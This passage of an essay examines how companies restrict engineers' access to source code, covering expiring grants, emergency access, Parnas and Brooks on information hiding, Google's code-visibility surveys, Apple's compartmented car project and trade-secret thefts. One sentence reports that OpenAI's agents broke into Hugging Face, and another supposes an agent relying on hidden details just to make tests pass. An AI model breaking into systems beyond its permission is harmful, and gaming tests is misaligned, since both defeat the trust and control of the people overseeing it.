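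Google does not seem to use expiring access for reading code. Google Cloud's list of what manual and automated checks control includes customer data, critical operations on production systems and changes to source code, but not reading source code. This fits with Google's open main repository.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service called AccessManager, in which grants for sensitive resources expired unless renewed. The service sent each request to the approvers named in a policy, and access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles to people who might otherwise have asked for a broad one, and people checked its suggestions.

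The 2024 post lists algorithmic secrets among the assets OpenAI wanted to protect, but it doesn't say how long access grants lasted or whether training code counted as a sensitive resource. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, says OpenAI had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges". Some standing privileges had evidently remained two years after the first post.

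### Choosing the default period

A short period leaves less unneeded access but produces more requests. If Priya needs each of her 12 directories for 60 days, the options look like this, with renewals counted as requests:

| Length of each grant | Requests a year | Directories she can read at one time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 108 | about 2 |
| 30 days | 24 | about 2 |
| 90 days | 12 | about 3 |
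| 1 year | 12 | 12 |
| No expiry | 12 | 48 after four years |

Any expiry period of up to a few months gives most of the benefit. Shortening it from 90 days to 30 closes one more directory and doubles the number of requests. Shortening it further to seven days closes no more directories, and a company with 1,000 engineers like Priya would have to handle over 400 requests every working day.

Ben, however, needs `ranking` only for an afternoon, so a 90-day default would give him access for 89 days longer than he needs. A company therefore probably needs at least two defaults, perhaps a day or a week for visitors and 90 days for people who work on the code.

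An AI agent's access can last for as little as a single action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that standing rights suit agents badly because an agent doesn't know in advance which tools and files its task will require. A written task may therefore not fully show what code an agent needs. The paper proposes checking each action as the agent attempts it. The agent would hold a permanent credential that only proves its identity, and would receive permission for each action separately. The paper also notes that there is no widely adopted way to express the purpose a person approved so that a server can enforce it. The server can check that Ben's bug report exists, but not that reading `formula.py` would help to fix the bug.

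A company could instead remove rights that people don't use. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* describes a method that narrows permissions on Amazon's cloud to those that appear in the logs over a period such as 90 days. This needs no approvers, but a spy who opens secret code every month keeps access to it.

### Emergency access

If the cooking app fails at three in the morning because of a fault in `ranking`, the engineer on duty can't wait for Carla to wake up. Companies therefore keep an emergency route, often called break-glass access. In a common version, the engineer grants herself access, and someone reviews her actions the next day.

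A review the next day is good enough for changes but too late to keep the formula secret. Google requires a second person's approval for its most critical services, even in an emergency, and for sufficiently sensitive ones the request must refer to an emergency in progress. The cooking company could do the same by having two engineers on duty, neither of whom needs to be on Carla's team.

The approval system can also fail and lock everybody out. For that case alone, Google lets one person get into a machine without approval. It keeps the necessary keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session.

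### Copies, approvals and delays

Expiry protects secret code less than it protects production systems. Someone whose production role expires can no longer delete data, but Ben keeps his clone of `ranking` after his grant ends. The clone includes the full history, so one day of access gives him every past version of the formula, just as four years would. Expiry only keeps him from getting later versions.

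Priya could also have copied all 48 directories over four years, with or without expiry. Expiry helps most against a thief who takes over her account, and against Priya herself if she decides to steal code only when she is about to leave. Even then, the company has to make sure her old clones are gone.

Approvers are another weak point. Carla gains little by refusing a colleague, and after many reasonable requests she may stop reading the reasons. Google, GitHub and OpenAI don't state in these accounts what share of requests their approvers refuse. The best evidence is the low removal rate in access reviews, though reviewing existing access is a different task from approving new requests.

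Even an approval that Carla gives without thinking offers some protection, because a thief using Ben's account has to invent a reason and send it to her. According to *Enabling just-in-time access to Google Cloud resources* (2022), Microsoft's Azure lets a company choose between approval by several people and "self-elevation", in which users activate the extra rights themselves. Self-elevation gives up this protection, and mainly prevents accidents and leaves a record for investigators.

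The same three companies don't report how long people wait for approval either. In SailPoint's *2024 State of Identity Security in Financial Services* (2024), a survey by an identity software vendor, 39% of respondents named delays in granting or changing access among their top challenges, but the figure doesn't show whether the delays lasted minutes or weeks.

A company can shorten the wait by letting programs approve routine requests or by naming more approvers, although each new approver has an account that a thief could use. Renewals needn't cause delay if Priya asks before the old grant ends. The first request for each directory is harder to speed up, because she often doesn't know she needs the code until she is stuck.

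## What seeing all the code is worth to developers

Engineers who can open any file don't have to work out in advance which ones they will need. Programmers have argued since the early 1970s about whether this access makes software better or worse. More recently, Google has asked its engineers what they think of it and logged how they use it.

### The dispute between Brooks and Parnas

Frederick Brooks wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* about his work on IBM's Operating System/360 in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, a chapter for the book's anniversary edition, Brooks (1995) recalls that the project let all programmers see all material. Each had a copy of the project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. Harlan Mills, another software engineer, argued for this kind of openness because people do better work when colleagues can look at it, and because colleagues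 find mistakes.

The computer scientist David Parnas thought programmers should not see the inside of each other's code. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program into modules, by which he meant pieces of work for different people. The program takes lines of text, makes new lines by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all of them in alphabetical order. From "bake the bread" it makes "the bread bake" and "bread bake the".

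In the first design, each module handles one step, such as rotating or sorting the lines, and the modules all access the stored lines directly. If someone changes how the program stores the lines, every module has to change. In the second design, one module stores the lines, and the others call it to get a particular character of a particular word. Only that module has to change if the storage format does.

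Parnas called the principle behind the second design information hiding, meaning that each module hides a design decision from all the others. He expected it to let groups work separately with little communication. He applied it strictly enough to criticize his own second design for specifying the order of the rotated lines, which other modules didn't need.

A programming language can enforce this kind of hiding while everyone can still read the files. But in 1971 Parnas also argued for controlling what programmers know. He reasoned, according to Adrian Colyer's summary in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), that good programmers use whatever information they have. Suppose Ben reads the code of `units`, notices that its list of measurements is in alphabetical order, and writes `shopping` to rely on this. If Ana later adds "pinch" at the end of the list, `shopping`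 stops working, although she never promised to keep the list in order.

Parnas didn't think it was enough to ask Ben for restraint, because Ben "should not possess information that he should not use". Colyer wondered whether Parnas would still say in 2016 that sharing source code outside the team that wrote it was harmful. Parnas answered in the comments that he would, and that other developers should get documentation of the interface instead of the code.

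In 1975 Brooks dismissed Parnas's idea as a "recipe for disaster". Twenty years later he wrote, "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." He had come to believe that programmers could build much more if they assembled large ready-made pieces without dealing with their internal details, and that programs built this way were easier to change.

Brooks didn't withdraw everything he had said in favor of openness. He added that either method can end in disaster. A programmer who can see the other side of an interface knows exactly what it does, and hiding that knowledge leads to bugs. Because his reasons were about design, his concession supports private interfaces more than locked files.

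### Hiding for quality and hiding for secrecy

Parnas's argument doesn't by itself justify closing code to prevent theft. He considered restricting information within a development group far more important than keeping it from competitors, and joked that much of the information would only harm a competitor who used it.

The two aims lead to different choices at the cooking company. Parnas's argument applies most strongly to `units`, because several projects use it and could come to depend on its details. It applies less to `ranking`, which only `recipes` uses. A company worried about theft would close `ranking` and leave `units` open, so it would get little of the benefit Parnas described.

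Parnas also wanted documented interfaces to take the place of the hidden code. In a second comment he complained that people had adopted the idea of not releasing information about code but had been unwilling to spend time documenting interfaces. His earlier paper *Software Engineering or Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs* compares the designer's task to walking a tightrope. Programmers with too little information about other modules can't write efficient code, while those with too much may build on details that were never meant to last.

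The same paper describes a 1971 experiment in which twenty students, working independently, wrote modules of the line-rotating program from written specifications. Five students produced modules that failed to meet the specification. The other fifteen modules could be combined into 192 versions of the program. Parnas's assistants tested 25 of these versions, and all of them worked. Parnas described the result as "Unprecedented!" in his lecture slides, *Modularization by Information Hiding*.

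The result was good, but Parnas estimated that one good programmer could write the program in a week or two. He acknowledged that new methods work well when enthusiastic researchers apply them to small problems, so he moved on to operating systems. There he found that "not everything can be hidden", because computers handled input and output differently and hiding the differences made the software inefficient.

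He also found that information hiding makes errors harder to deal with, because the information needed to understand an error is often in another module. An engineer on `recipes` has this problem when the recipes appear in a strange order and `ranking` is closed. In the student experiment, though, people could tell which module had caused an error without knowing any of them in detail. The engineer would then at least know whom to ask.

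Closing the source doesn't remove unwanted dependence either. A developer of Hadoop, an open-source system for storing and processing data, described a case in a comment on Colyer's article. Hadoop's file storage happened to let several parts of a program write at the same time, though the general rules for that kind of code didn't require it. HBase, a database that runs on Hadoop, relied on this and broke when a new encrypted version of the storage didn't allow it. The developer thought few people could read Hadoop's storage code in any depth. People came to depend on the behavior because it worked when they tried it, and they could have tried it without the source.

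### What Google's engineers said

In 2018, Jaspan and colleagues surveyed Google engineers about what they gained from a shared codebase. They invited 1,902 people, chosen at random from a population of 23,000, and 869 (46%) completed the survey. To qualify, an engineer had to have worked at Google for at least three months, changed code in the shared repository in the previous six months, and spent an average of five hours a week in the company's developer tools.

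In one pair of questions, engineers rated how important it was to be able to search almost all the source code and to edit code from almost any project. They rated each ability for its effect on their speed and on the quality of their code. The researchers then compared the answers with a year of logs, from 2016, of the files engineers opened in the company's code browser and the changes they committed.

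| | Reading | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who called it extremely important to their speed | 79% | 17% |
| Engineers who called it extremely important to code quality | 67% | 12% |
| Median engineer's activity outside their own product area | 28% of file views | 5% of commits |
| The same, excluding common files and engineers with few commits | 17% | 4% |

Only 4% of the engineers rated searching the code below "very important" for speed, while 57% rated editing it below that level. Their answers about quality fit Mills's view that openness improves code, but they show what the engineers believed, not how many mistakes they made.

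The survey also asked the 379 engineers who had worked with multiple repositories at another company to compare Google's codebase with the last multi-repo codebase they had used. Of these engineers, 83% were extremely or moderately satisfied with Google's, and 22% with the other. Most of them, 326 or 86%, preferred Google's (the paper's text gives 88%). In explaining why, they mentioned being able to see the code 98 times, almost twice as often as any other reason.

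Google's developer tools are unusually good, so this preference might have had little to do with the repository. To test this, Jaspan and colleagues asked whether engineers would rather have Google's codebase in one repository or in several smaller ones. The share of respondents who preferred one repository fell to 79%. Their most common reason was now speed, followed by easier dependency management and then visibility.

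That question didn't specify who could read the smaller repositories. An engineer could prefer a single repository because it avoids diamond dependencies and still expect to read everything in either case, so the 79% preference for one repository doesn't show how much engineers value open reading. A separate result, that 79% called searching extremely important to their speed, is better evidence because its question concerned access to the code.

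### Who wanted privacy

Of the same 379 engineers, 227 also commented on the benefits of the multi-repo codebases they had left. The most common answer was stable dependencies, with 60 mentions, followed by "none" or "very little", with 50. Only ten answers concerned privacy, although the paper's abstract says that multiple repositories offer "significant access control" benefits.

Ten is a small number, but it doesn't measure how much privacy is worth to a company. The engineers were describing what had helped their own work, and they wouldn't normally be the ones harmed if someone stole the code. A security team would presumably have answered differently.

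Some of the other benefits of separate repositories don't require secrecy. Engineers said they had worked faster in multi-repo codebases because the code was smaller, builds took less time, and they could choose their own tools. A company could offer all this and still let everybody read every repository. A small minority thought that the difficulty of updating dependencies improved quality, since people added fewer of them and took more care over interfaces they couldn't fix later. This resembles Parnas's argument, except that the discipline comes from separate versions rather than hidden code.

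### How much engineers read outside their own area

Jaspan and colleagues used logs to check whether engineers use the access they say they value. They sorted about 28,000 engineers and most of the code into Google's twelve product areas. They used project records to decide which area owned a directory, and where these were missing or unclear, they looked at who had reviewed changes to it. They then counted how often engineers opened or changed files belonging to other areas.

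For the median engineer, 28% of files opened and 5% of changes made were in another product area. These figures leave out much reading of other teams' code, because the average product area had more than 2,300 engineers and an engineer may open files from a hundred other teams within the same area. The logs also omit files that engineers opened in their own editors, which was less common.

Some of the outside reading concerned libraries that everybody uses, so the researchers excluded the most heavily viewed directories, build configuration files, and files that define how services communicate. This lowered the median from 28% to 18%. They call the change minor, though a fall of more than a third seems larger than that. Excluding engineers with fewer than 20 commits in the year brought it to 17%. This lower figure is probably more useful to a company considering closing code, because it would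 be unlikely to close its common libraries.

Even with these exclusions, a tenth of the engineers made at least 57% of their file views outside their own product area, while another tenth made 3% or less. If Google had closed each area to engineers from the others, the first group would have lost more than half of what they read, and the second would hardly have noticed. A company with such a rule would need exceptions for engineers who read a lot of code outside their area, and their accounts would then be the most valuable ones to steal.

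A count of views doesn't show how many were useful. Opening a file is easy when all code is open, so some of these views may have been idle curiosity, while a five-minute look at an unfamiliar file may have saved a developer a week of work.

### Reasons to doubt the survey

All the survey answers come from Google, and almost all the researchers worked there. Jaspan and colleagues acknowledge that engineers who dislike a shared repository may have avoided Google or left it, and they suggest that other companies run the same survey. The 379 people with multi-repo experience had all left the employers they were comparing with Google, which probably lowered their ratings of those employers.

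The researchers note that the order of the questions may also have primed engineers to mention visibility. The survey asked about searching and editing code before it asked them to describe the benefits of each codebase in their own words.

Another problem is how the researchers sorted the answers. If an engineer wrote only the name of Google's code browsing tool, they counted the answer under both "visibility" and "developer tools". Some of the praise for open code may therefore be praise for a good search tool. The answers from people with open-source experience also suggest this. They were comparing Google's code with projects that anyone can read, yet they still named visibility 63 times as a benefit of Google's codebase.

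These doubts affect the size of the preference more than its direction. The gap between reading and changing code appears in the answers about speed, in the answers about quality and in the logs, which priming can't affect. This is a problem for a company that wants to protect secrets, because protecting them means removing the read access its engineers value.

### What people look for when they search

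Two studies of Google's internal search tool show in more detail how engineers use open code. For *How Developers Search for Code* (2015), Sadowski, Stolee and Elbaum observed 27 developers for two weeks. A browser extension showed the developers a short survey before they searched, at most ten times a day, and the researchers matched the answers with the search logs. The developers averaged 12 searches each per weekday, with a median of six.

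About 61% of the answers concerned code that the searcher already knew well or somewhat, and 37% concerned unfamiliar code. This suggests that most of these searches would still succeed under need-to-know, if engineers have access to the projects they work on. Searches to learn how to use something involved unfamiliar code more often, in 53% of cases.

Speed is harder to preserve. The median search session lasted about 90 seconds. If Carla takes an hour to approve Ben's request for access to `ranking`, he waits 40 times as long as that. He may guess instead of asking.

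The 27 developers were volunteers whom at least one of the researchers knew, so they may have searched more than most. Stolee, Welp and colleagues (2025), in *10 Years Later*, repeated the survey on a much larger scale between July 2022 and January 2023. Its main question, about the reason for a search, received 1,286 answers:

| Main reason for searching | Earlier study | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
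| To read code and understand what it does | 26% | 37% |
| To find an example of how to do something | 34% | 28% |
| To find a particular place in the code | 16% | 18% |
| To learn why something fails or what a change would affect | 16% | 9% |
| To learn who changed a file, or when | 8% | 4% |

Reading for understanding had become the most common reason. The comparison is rough because the earlier percentages come from a few people answering many times in their own words. The later survey also had low response rates, at 7.2% for this question and between 2.8% and 7.9% across all three parts.

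A less obvious drawback of closing code is that it hides examples of how to use the code that stays open. Of 57 people who said what kind of example they were searching for, 39 wanted production code, meaning code in real use, and 25 wanted a separate example like one in a tutorial (some wanted both). If a shared library is open but the programs that use it are closed, an engineer can read the library but has no real example of how to call it. Newcomers at an AI developer that closed its training code would have the same difficulty.

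Closed code can also make search results misleading. Abseil's *Code Search*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, lists questions the search tool can answer with a click or two, including where a function is used. If `ranking` is closed and the tool omits its files from Ana's results, she may conclude that nothing there calls the function she wants to delete. The tool could show a notice that some results are hidden, though this would reveal a little about the closed code.

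Reviewers also need to read code beyond the change itself. In a separate part of the 2022–23 survey, 44 people were using the search tool while reviewing a colleague's change, 19 to understand code and 12 to find a particular place in it. If a reviewer can't open the code around a change, the company loses some of the checking that Mills valued.

### Whether AI agents gain from seeing more code

Google's engineers kept searching code at a steady rate as AI tools spread. Stolee and colleagues analyzed search logs from January 2022 to mid-2024, covering roughly 100,000 users a quarter, and found an average of about seven searches per user per workday. They take this as evidence that code search remains essential with or without AI.

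The logs end before AI agents did much programming, and the search tool had no AI features at the time. The average includes people who searched only once in a quarter, so it could hide changes among the heaviest users. The researchers counted searches written by people, so their counts don't measure what an agent gains from reading more code.

An agent needs much of the same information as an engineer. If Ana asks one to change a function in `units`, it has to find the calls, understand what each one expects, and look for examples to copy. It can read files much faster than she can, so access to every caller should help the agent at least as much as it helps her. The agent also has fewer other sources of information, since Ana can ask a colleague why `ranking` handles spoons differently.

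Parnas's warning applies to agents too, perhaps more strongly. An agent working on `shopping` might copy part of the formula in `ranking`, or rely on the order of a list in `units`, because that is the quickest way to make the tests pass. Agents can also take into account only a limited amount of text at once, so irrelevant files may get in their way. Google's test of a customized model on its own programmers doesn't settle whether broad access helps agents, because the model learned from the company's code in training rather than by opening files during a task.

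A company could measure how much seeing all the code helps AI agents more easily than it could for people, because an agent can repeat a task without remembering the first attempt. It could take a few hundred changes that its engineers have already completed and have agents attempt each one twice, first with access to the whole repository and then with access to only the directories that the task names. The company would then compare how many attempts pass the tests and how often reviewers reject the result. It would learn little about how much people lose when their access is restricted, however, because people read more slowly and learn from what they read.

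### Measuring the cost of closing open code

Google's code stayed open throughout the 2018 survey and the two studies of code search, so none of them measured what happens when a company closes code that used to be open. Jaspan and colleagues compared Google with other companies, but those companies differed in their tools, size and products as well as in who could read the code. Developers' stated preference for openness also can't be converted into an estimate of the hours they would lose without it.

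Before a company closes off any code, it can use access logs to partly estimate what developers would lose. The cooking company could record for three months who opens files in `ranking`. Suppose nine of the 36 engineers outside the team do so, six of the nine work on `recipes`, and most of them open the file that explains the order of the results. The company could then write a page of documentation about the order, give one or two engineers on `recipes` standing access, and expect few complaints from the rest. If 30 engineers had opened `ranking` every week, the decision would be much harder.

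The company would need a record of who opens which file, which Google has but a Git server doesn't provide. The logs would also leave out engineers who will need `ranking` next year, and they would include anyone who opened the files to steal the code.

A company could measure how restricting access affects speed by closing directories in stages and comparing how long similar tasks take in teams with and without access. With 40 engineers, differences between individuals would hide the effect, but a company with thousands could learn something in a few months. The effect on quality would take longer to appear and be harder to measure, because the company would have to estimate how many mistakes colleagues would have noticed if they had been able to read the code.

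## How Apple works with divided code and teams

Google lets nearly all its engineers read nearly all its code. Apple does roughly the opposite on its secret projects, and employees need formal permission even to know about one. Apple says little publicly about this system, but it explained it to the FBI in 2018 and 2019, when agents were investigating engineers from its self-driving car project. The court papers give unusually precise figures, but they may slightly overstate how careful Apple was. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so prosecutors had a reason to emphasize Apple's precautions.

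### Disclosure

Apple calls admitting someone to a project "disclosure". According to former employees cited by Business Insider, the term covers what staff may know about the products they work on, and people are disclosed if their job requires it. The disclosed people form a compartment, much like what OpenAI staff reportedly call a tent.

Proudfoot (2018), in *Criminal Complaint*, sets out the procedure. Eric Proudfoot was the FBI agent investigating Xiaolang Zhang, a hardware engineer on the car project. To join that project, an employee went through these steps:

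1. Someone already disclosed on the project agreed to sponsor the employee.
2. The sponsor filed a request in an internal tool and gave a business reason.
3. An administrator approved or refused it, and the tool kept a record.
4. The employee attended secrecy training for the project, in person.
5. To reach the project's confidential databases, the employee made a separate request, unless Apple had designated them a "core employee".

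A disclosed employee could discuss the project with other disclosed people but could not admit anyone else to it. The training warned staff that they could lose their jobs for giving information to colleagues outside the project, or even for confirming it. It also told them to keep project information from their families.

Apple's rules go further than closing a directory. When Ben, at the cooking company, wants to read `ranking`, he knows it exists and can ask Carla. Under those rules he would not know it existed, so Carla's team would have to start the request. Just-in-time access works badly when engineers haven't heard of the code. According to Fortune (2019), even the building that housed Apple's car project did not list it, so only disclosed employees knew it was there.

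### How many people could see the car project

| Group | People | Share of Apple's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed on the project, 2018 | about 5,000 | 4% |
| Able to reach at least one of its databases, 2018 | about 2,700 | 2% |
| Core employees, early 2019 | about 1,200 | 1% |

Proudfoot gives the first two figures, for a time when Apple had over 135,000 full-time employees. The third comes from the complaint against Jizhong Chen, another engineer on the project, which Fortune and Business Insider describe. Only core employees could enter the project's building, and they received database access without asking. If the number of core employees did not change much between the two complaints, at least 1,500 other people must have requested access and received it.

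A thief who took over a random Apple employee's account would have had about a one in 50 chance of reaching a database, compared with one in ten for `ranking` at the cooking company.

Still, the 2,700 readers in Apple's car compartment were a large group, slightly more than the number of engineers in an average product area at Google. Google's engineers do a noticeable part of their reading outside their own area, so if Apple's engineers work at all like them, closing off a group of that size would hinder their work.

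### Inside the compartment

The disclosure procedure does not specify who on the car project could read which code. The best evidence of that comes from a third case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) of Weibao Wang. Wang joined Apple as a software engineer in March 2016, on a team that developed algorithms for labeling real-world objects. Prosecutors say his devices held the project's entire source code, along with other confidential material, when agents searched his home in 2018.

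If that is right, an engineer on one team could copy every team's code, so Apple's codebase was almost open to engineers inside the closed project.

The first count of the indictment puts the theft of the "Entire Autonomy Source Code" in August 2016, five months after Wang joined Apple, but elsewhere it dates the code on his devices to around his departure in April 2018. A copy that he made early and kept updating would fit both dates, though the indictment names no version control system and doesn't explain the difference. These remain allegations, since Wang left the country before the grand jury charged him.

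Zhang's case suggests the same about documents. He designed and tested circuit boards that analyzed sensor data, yet the files he downloaded in his last days covered subjects such as the battery system and drivetrain suspension mounts. Some of the power requirements may have been relevant to his circuit boards, but it is harder to see why he needed the files on suspension mounts.

The two cases suggest that Apple carefully checked whether a person needed to know about the project, but was much less careful about which parts of it they needed. Neither case shows whether Apple kept the car's code in one repository or many, or how it divides the code of products it already sells.

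### Three engineers who were already inside

Zhang joined the project in December 2015 and attended its secrecy training two days later. In April 2018 he took paternity leave and traveled to China. On April 30 he met with his supervisor and said that he was resigning and would be working for XMotors, a Chinese electric car company also known as Xpeng. The supervisor found him evasive and called in Apple's security staff, who took his work devices and disabled his accounts.

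By then he had copied the files. When Apple went through its records the next day, it found 3,390 rows of activity by Zhang in one database on April 28 and 29, more than twice as many as in the nine months from July 2017 to March 2018. Badge records and camera footage also showed that he was in the project's laboratories that Saturday night, and he left carrying a large box.

He later admitted sending the data to his wife's laptop with AirDrop, which passes files directly between nearby Apple devices. He told the FBI that he wanted to keep access to the files after returning his work laptop. He also admitted taking two circuit boards and a server.

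Two measures might have helped. The first is suspending accounts during leave. Apple's policy forbade what Zhang did during his leave, but his accounts kept working. Suspending them would have blocked the April 28 downloads, although he could have made them in March instead. The second is an enclave, a separate computing environment with its own rules for what may leave. The protections Proudfoot lists all govern who may enter the databases. Apple's rules forbade moving files to a personal laptop, but none of those protections prevented an employee with access from doing so. An enclave is meant to prevent such transfers.

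Apple noticed Wang's activity even later. He had accepted a job with the US subsidiary of a Chinese company in November 2017 but stayed at Apple until April 16, 2018, and did not tell his supervisor where he was going. Apple reviewed its access logs in May, when it was also investigating Zhang, and saw that Wang had opened large amounts of sensitive material shortly before leaving. Agents searched both men's homes on June 27. Wang told them he had no travel plans and flew to Guangzhou that night.

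Both engineers allegedly collected a great deal of material within days. These bursts of activity were obvious once someone looked, but as far as the court papers show, nobody did until the engineers had resigned.

Apple hired Chen in June 2018, sent him to secrecy training and made him one of the roughly 1,200 core employees, according to *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019). A colleague saw him photographing his screen and reported him, so the case did not depend on logs. According to the complaint, investigators found over 100 such photographs and a backup of his entire work computer on personal equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Second Apple worker charged with stealing robocar data for Chinese firm* (2019) puts the downloads at 2,000 files, including manuals and schematics. Agents arrested him the day before he was due to fly to China, where he had applied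 for a job with an autonomous vehicle company. He had told Apple he was visiting his sick father.

An access list can't stop an authorized reader from photographing a screen. But Apple had set the screen to display the user's name, and Chen's name appeared in the photographs. Such a label may make people hesitate, but it helps investigators only after they have found a photograph.

### What happened to them

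Zhang pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets in August 2022 (Hearing, 2022, *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee*). The count concerned a single 25-page file of circuit board schematics and carried up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors asked for one year, according to 9to5Mac, and Judge Edward Davila gave him 120 days. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024) also record three years of supervised release and $146,984 in restitution. Davila granted the government's request for a reduction under a provision for defendants who help the authorities. The sentence was about a third of what Linwei Ding received in September 2026 for taking AI trade secrets from Google, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

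Xpeng said it had no connection to Zhang's case, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). Chen pleaded not guilty, and his case was still pending in February 2024, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets*. Wang faces six counts if the United States can bring him back.

Apple has since sued Di Liu, a designer who had worked on its Vision Pro headset, over similar allegations. According to 9to5Mac, Apple alleged that he copied thousands of files to a personal cloud account in his last days at the company. The case ended in March 2026. Under the *[Proposed] Stipulation of Dismissal* (2026), Liu agreed to return Apple's confidential information and pay damages.

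### Gains and costs of dividing a company

Companies that work like Apple usually hope to reduce the number of people who can steal a secret, keep product launches a surprise, and help staff concentrate on their own work. The quality of the evidence varies greatly among these three benefits.

The reduction in readers is well documented, but how much theft it prevented is not. Only disclosed employees could copy files from these databases with their own accounts, and all three engineers were disclosed, so these cases can't be used to estimate how many undisclosed employees would have taken the same files if they could. Opening the databases to all of Apple would surely have multiplied thefts by less than 50, which is the factor if every employee were equally likely to steal. Car companies want to hire car engineers, and Apple's car engineers would have had access anyway. The protection against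 a randomly stolen account is much closer to the full factor of 50.

There is less evidence that secrecy preserves surprise. Proudfoot writes that Apple had never publicly revealed the details of its car research, but the criminal cases made public that 5,000 people were working on or near the project. Apple's staff also talk to reporters. In February 2025 Apple dropped a lawsuit against a former software engineer it had accused of leaking to journalists, on the day he apologized for a "profound and expensive mistake" (Varona, 2025, *Apple Drops Suit Over Leaks To Press As Engineer Apologizes*). The court papers contain no evidence on whether secrecy helps people concentrate.

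The drawbacks are even harder to document, because people don't file court complaints when two teams write the same program. To see how they arise, suppose the cooking company is secretly developing a kitchen scale that will send weights to the app, and only ten of the forty engineers are disclosed. The scale needs tenths of a gram, but `units` rounds to whole grams. The scale team can't ask Ana to change this without making her wonder why, so it writes its own converter. Six months later, shortly before the launch, the company discloses Ana, who then has a week to combine two converters that round differently.

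Secrecy also hurts research, because a researcher on a secret project can compare notes only with people disclosed on the same project. Another team may repeat a failed experiment because nobody was allowed to mention it. Apple's training listed unannounced features, schedules, staffing and code names as confidential, which leaves little that employees can safely tell an undisclosed colleague. Apple does let its AI researchers publish some papers, but a result published a year later doesn't help a colleague who needs to know this week why a training run failed.

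Most of this is reasoning from how disclosure works, and it doesn't show how large the loss is. A company deciding how to divide its AI teams would learn more from its own file logs than from Apple's reputation.

### Groves and Oppenheimer

The same argument arose in 1943 at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. The laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, run by General Leslie Groves, who divided the project strictly. Supervisors told workers only what they needed to know, and workers could discuss their jobs only with those supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves was the only person who knew the whole project.

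Groves first planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, did not entirely mind that, but he insisted that the scientists be able to talk freely among themselves, and in return he accepted tight controls on anything that left the site. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, opposition from the scientists Oppenheimer was recruiting forced Groves to give up the uniforms.

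Under rules Oppenheimer had set by June 1943, people could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or maintain security more easily. This is a looser test than need-to-know, and it would probably let Ben read `ranking`. Group leaders could grant access to particular pieces of information, division leaders could recommend general access in writing, and the library kept a list of who had received what. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, but he urged people to think before they spoke.

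The laboratory also started a technical colloquium, which soon met weekly. Groves complained that people there discussed too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that it raised morale, and he regarded such exchanges as essential for solving difficult problems. They settled on admitting scientists but not technicians or other employees. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from the project's sites in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, although Los Alamos needed both.

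The outcome favored Oppenheimer's side of the argument. The laboratory designed and made the weapons almost from scratch in less than three years, and the Department of Energy's history calls the colloquium an integrating force. David Hawkins's official history from 1946, quoted in Los Alamos Science (1983), describes the early work on the bomb as "seriously hampered" because no single organization in one place was doing it. Hawkins was writing about scattered sites, though, and not specifically about secrecy.

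The bomb's success doesn't prove that openness was necessary. Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical components, as Groves understood. Much of the rest of the project stayed divided and also succeeded.

Groves was right to worry about spies. Two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave the Soviet Union information about the design of the bomb without knowing about each other. The compromise over the colloquium would not have excluded either of them, because both were scientists. A stricter rule might have limited what they learned outside their own work, but the Department of Energy's history doesn't separate what they heard at the colloquium from what they knew from their jobs.

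Hall's information was valuable partly because it confirmed what Fuchs had already supplied. A rival with one stolen file can't be sure it is complete or genuine, and a second thief can remove that doubt. Risk therefore grows slightly faster than the number of people with access.

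## Broad internal access in trade secret cases

Apple confined its car project to a closed group, and the three engineers accused of stealing from it were all members. Google opens much more of its internal material to its staff. Courts have convicted two of its former engineers of stealing trade secrets, Anthony Levandowski in 2020 and Linwei Ding in 2026. In disputes over both thefts, lawyers argued that Google had guarded the files too loosely for them to count as secrets. xAI has also accused former engineers of taking its source code.

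### Reasonable measures

Under US law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it that way, and it is valuable because others don't know it. The law doesn't list those measures or require need-to-know access.

Suppose all forty engineers at the cooking company can read `ranking`, and Ben sells the formula to a competitor. If every engineer has signed a contract to keep the company's code confidential, the company can reasonably claim to have protected the formula. Its claim would be weaker if it had never told anyone that the formula was confidential, or if temporary workers without such a contract could read it.

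Judges can be lenient about how companies protect their trade secrets. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, describes a California case in which the company Neuron had shown photographs of its component layout to investors and possible partners. The slides were marked confidential, but none of the viewers had signed a confidentiality agreement. The judge still refused to reject the trade secret claim before trial, because an implied expectation of confidentiality can be enough at that stage. A jury might later have found Neuron's measures inadequate. Even so, a company that opens files only to employees bound by confidentiality agreements should be in a better position than Neuron was.

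Lawyers still advise companies to restrict access more. Fisher Phillips' *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict* (2026) advises employers to label their secrets and limit access to them. It lists restricting access by job function as one possible precaution, along with encrypted servers and software that detects large downloads.

### Levandowski and the design server

Levandowski helped start Google's self-driving car project, which became the separate company Waymo in December 2016. Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. According to its complaint, Levandowski looked up how to reach the project's hardware design server in December 2015, installed special software on his work laptop, and downloaded more than 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes). About two gigabytes concerned lidar, the laser sensors the cars use to measure distance. He then connected a memory card to the laptop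 for about eight hours and later reformatted the laptop.

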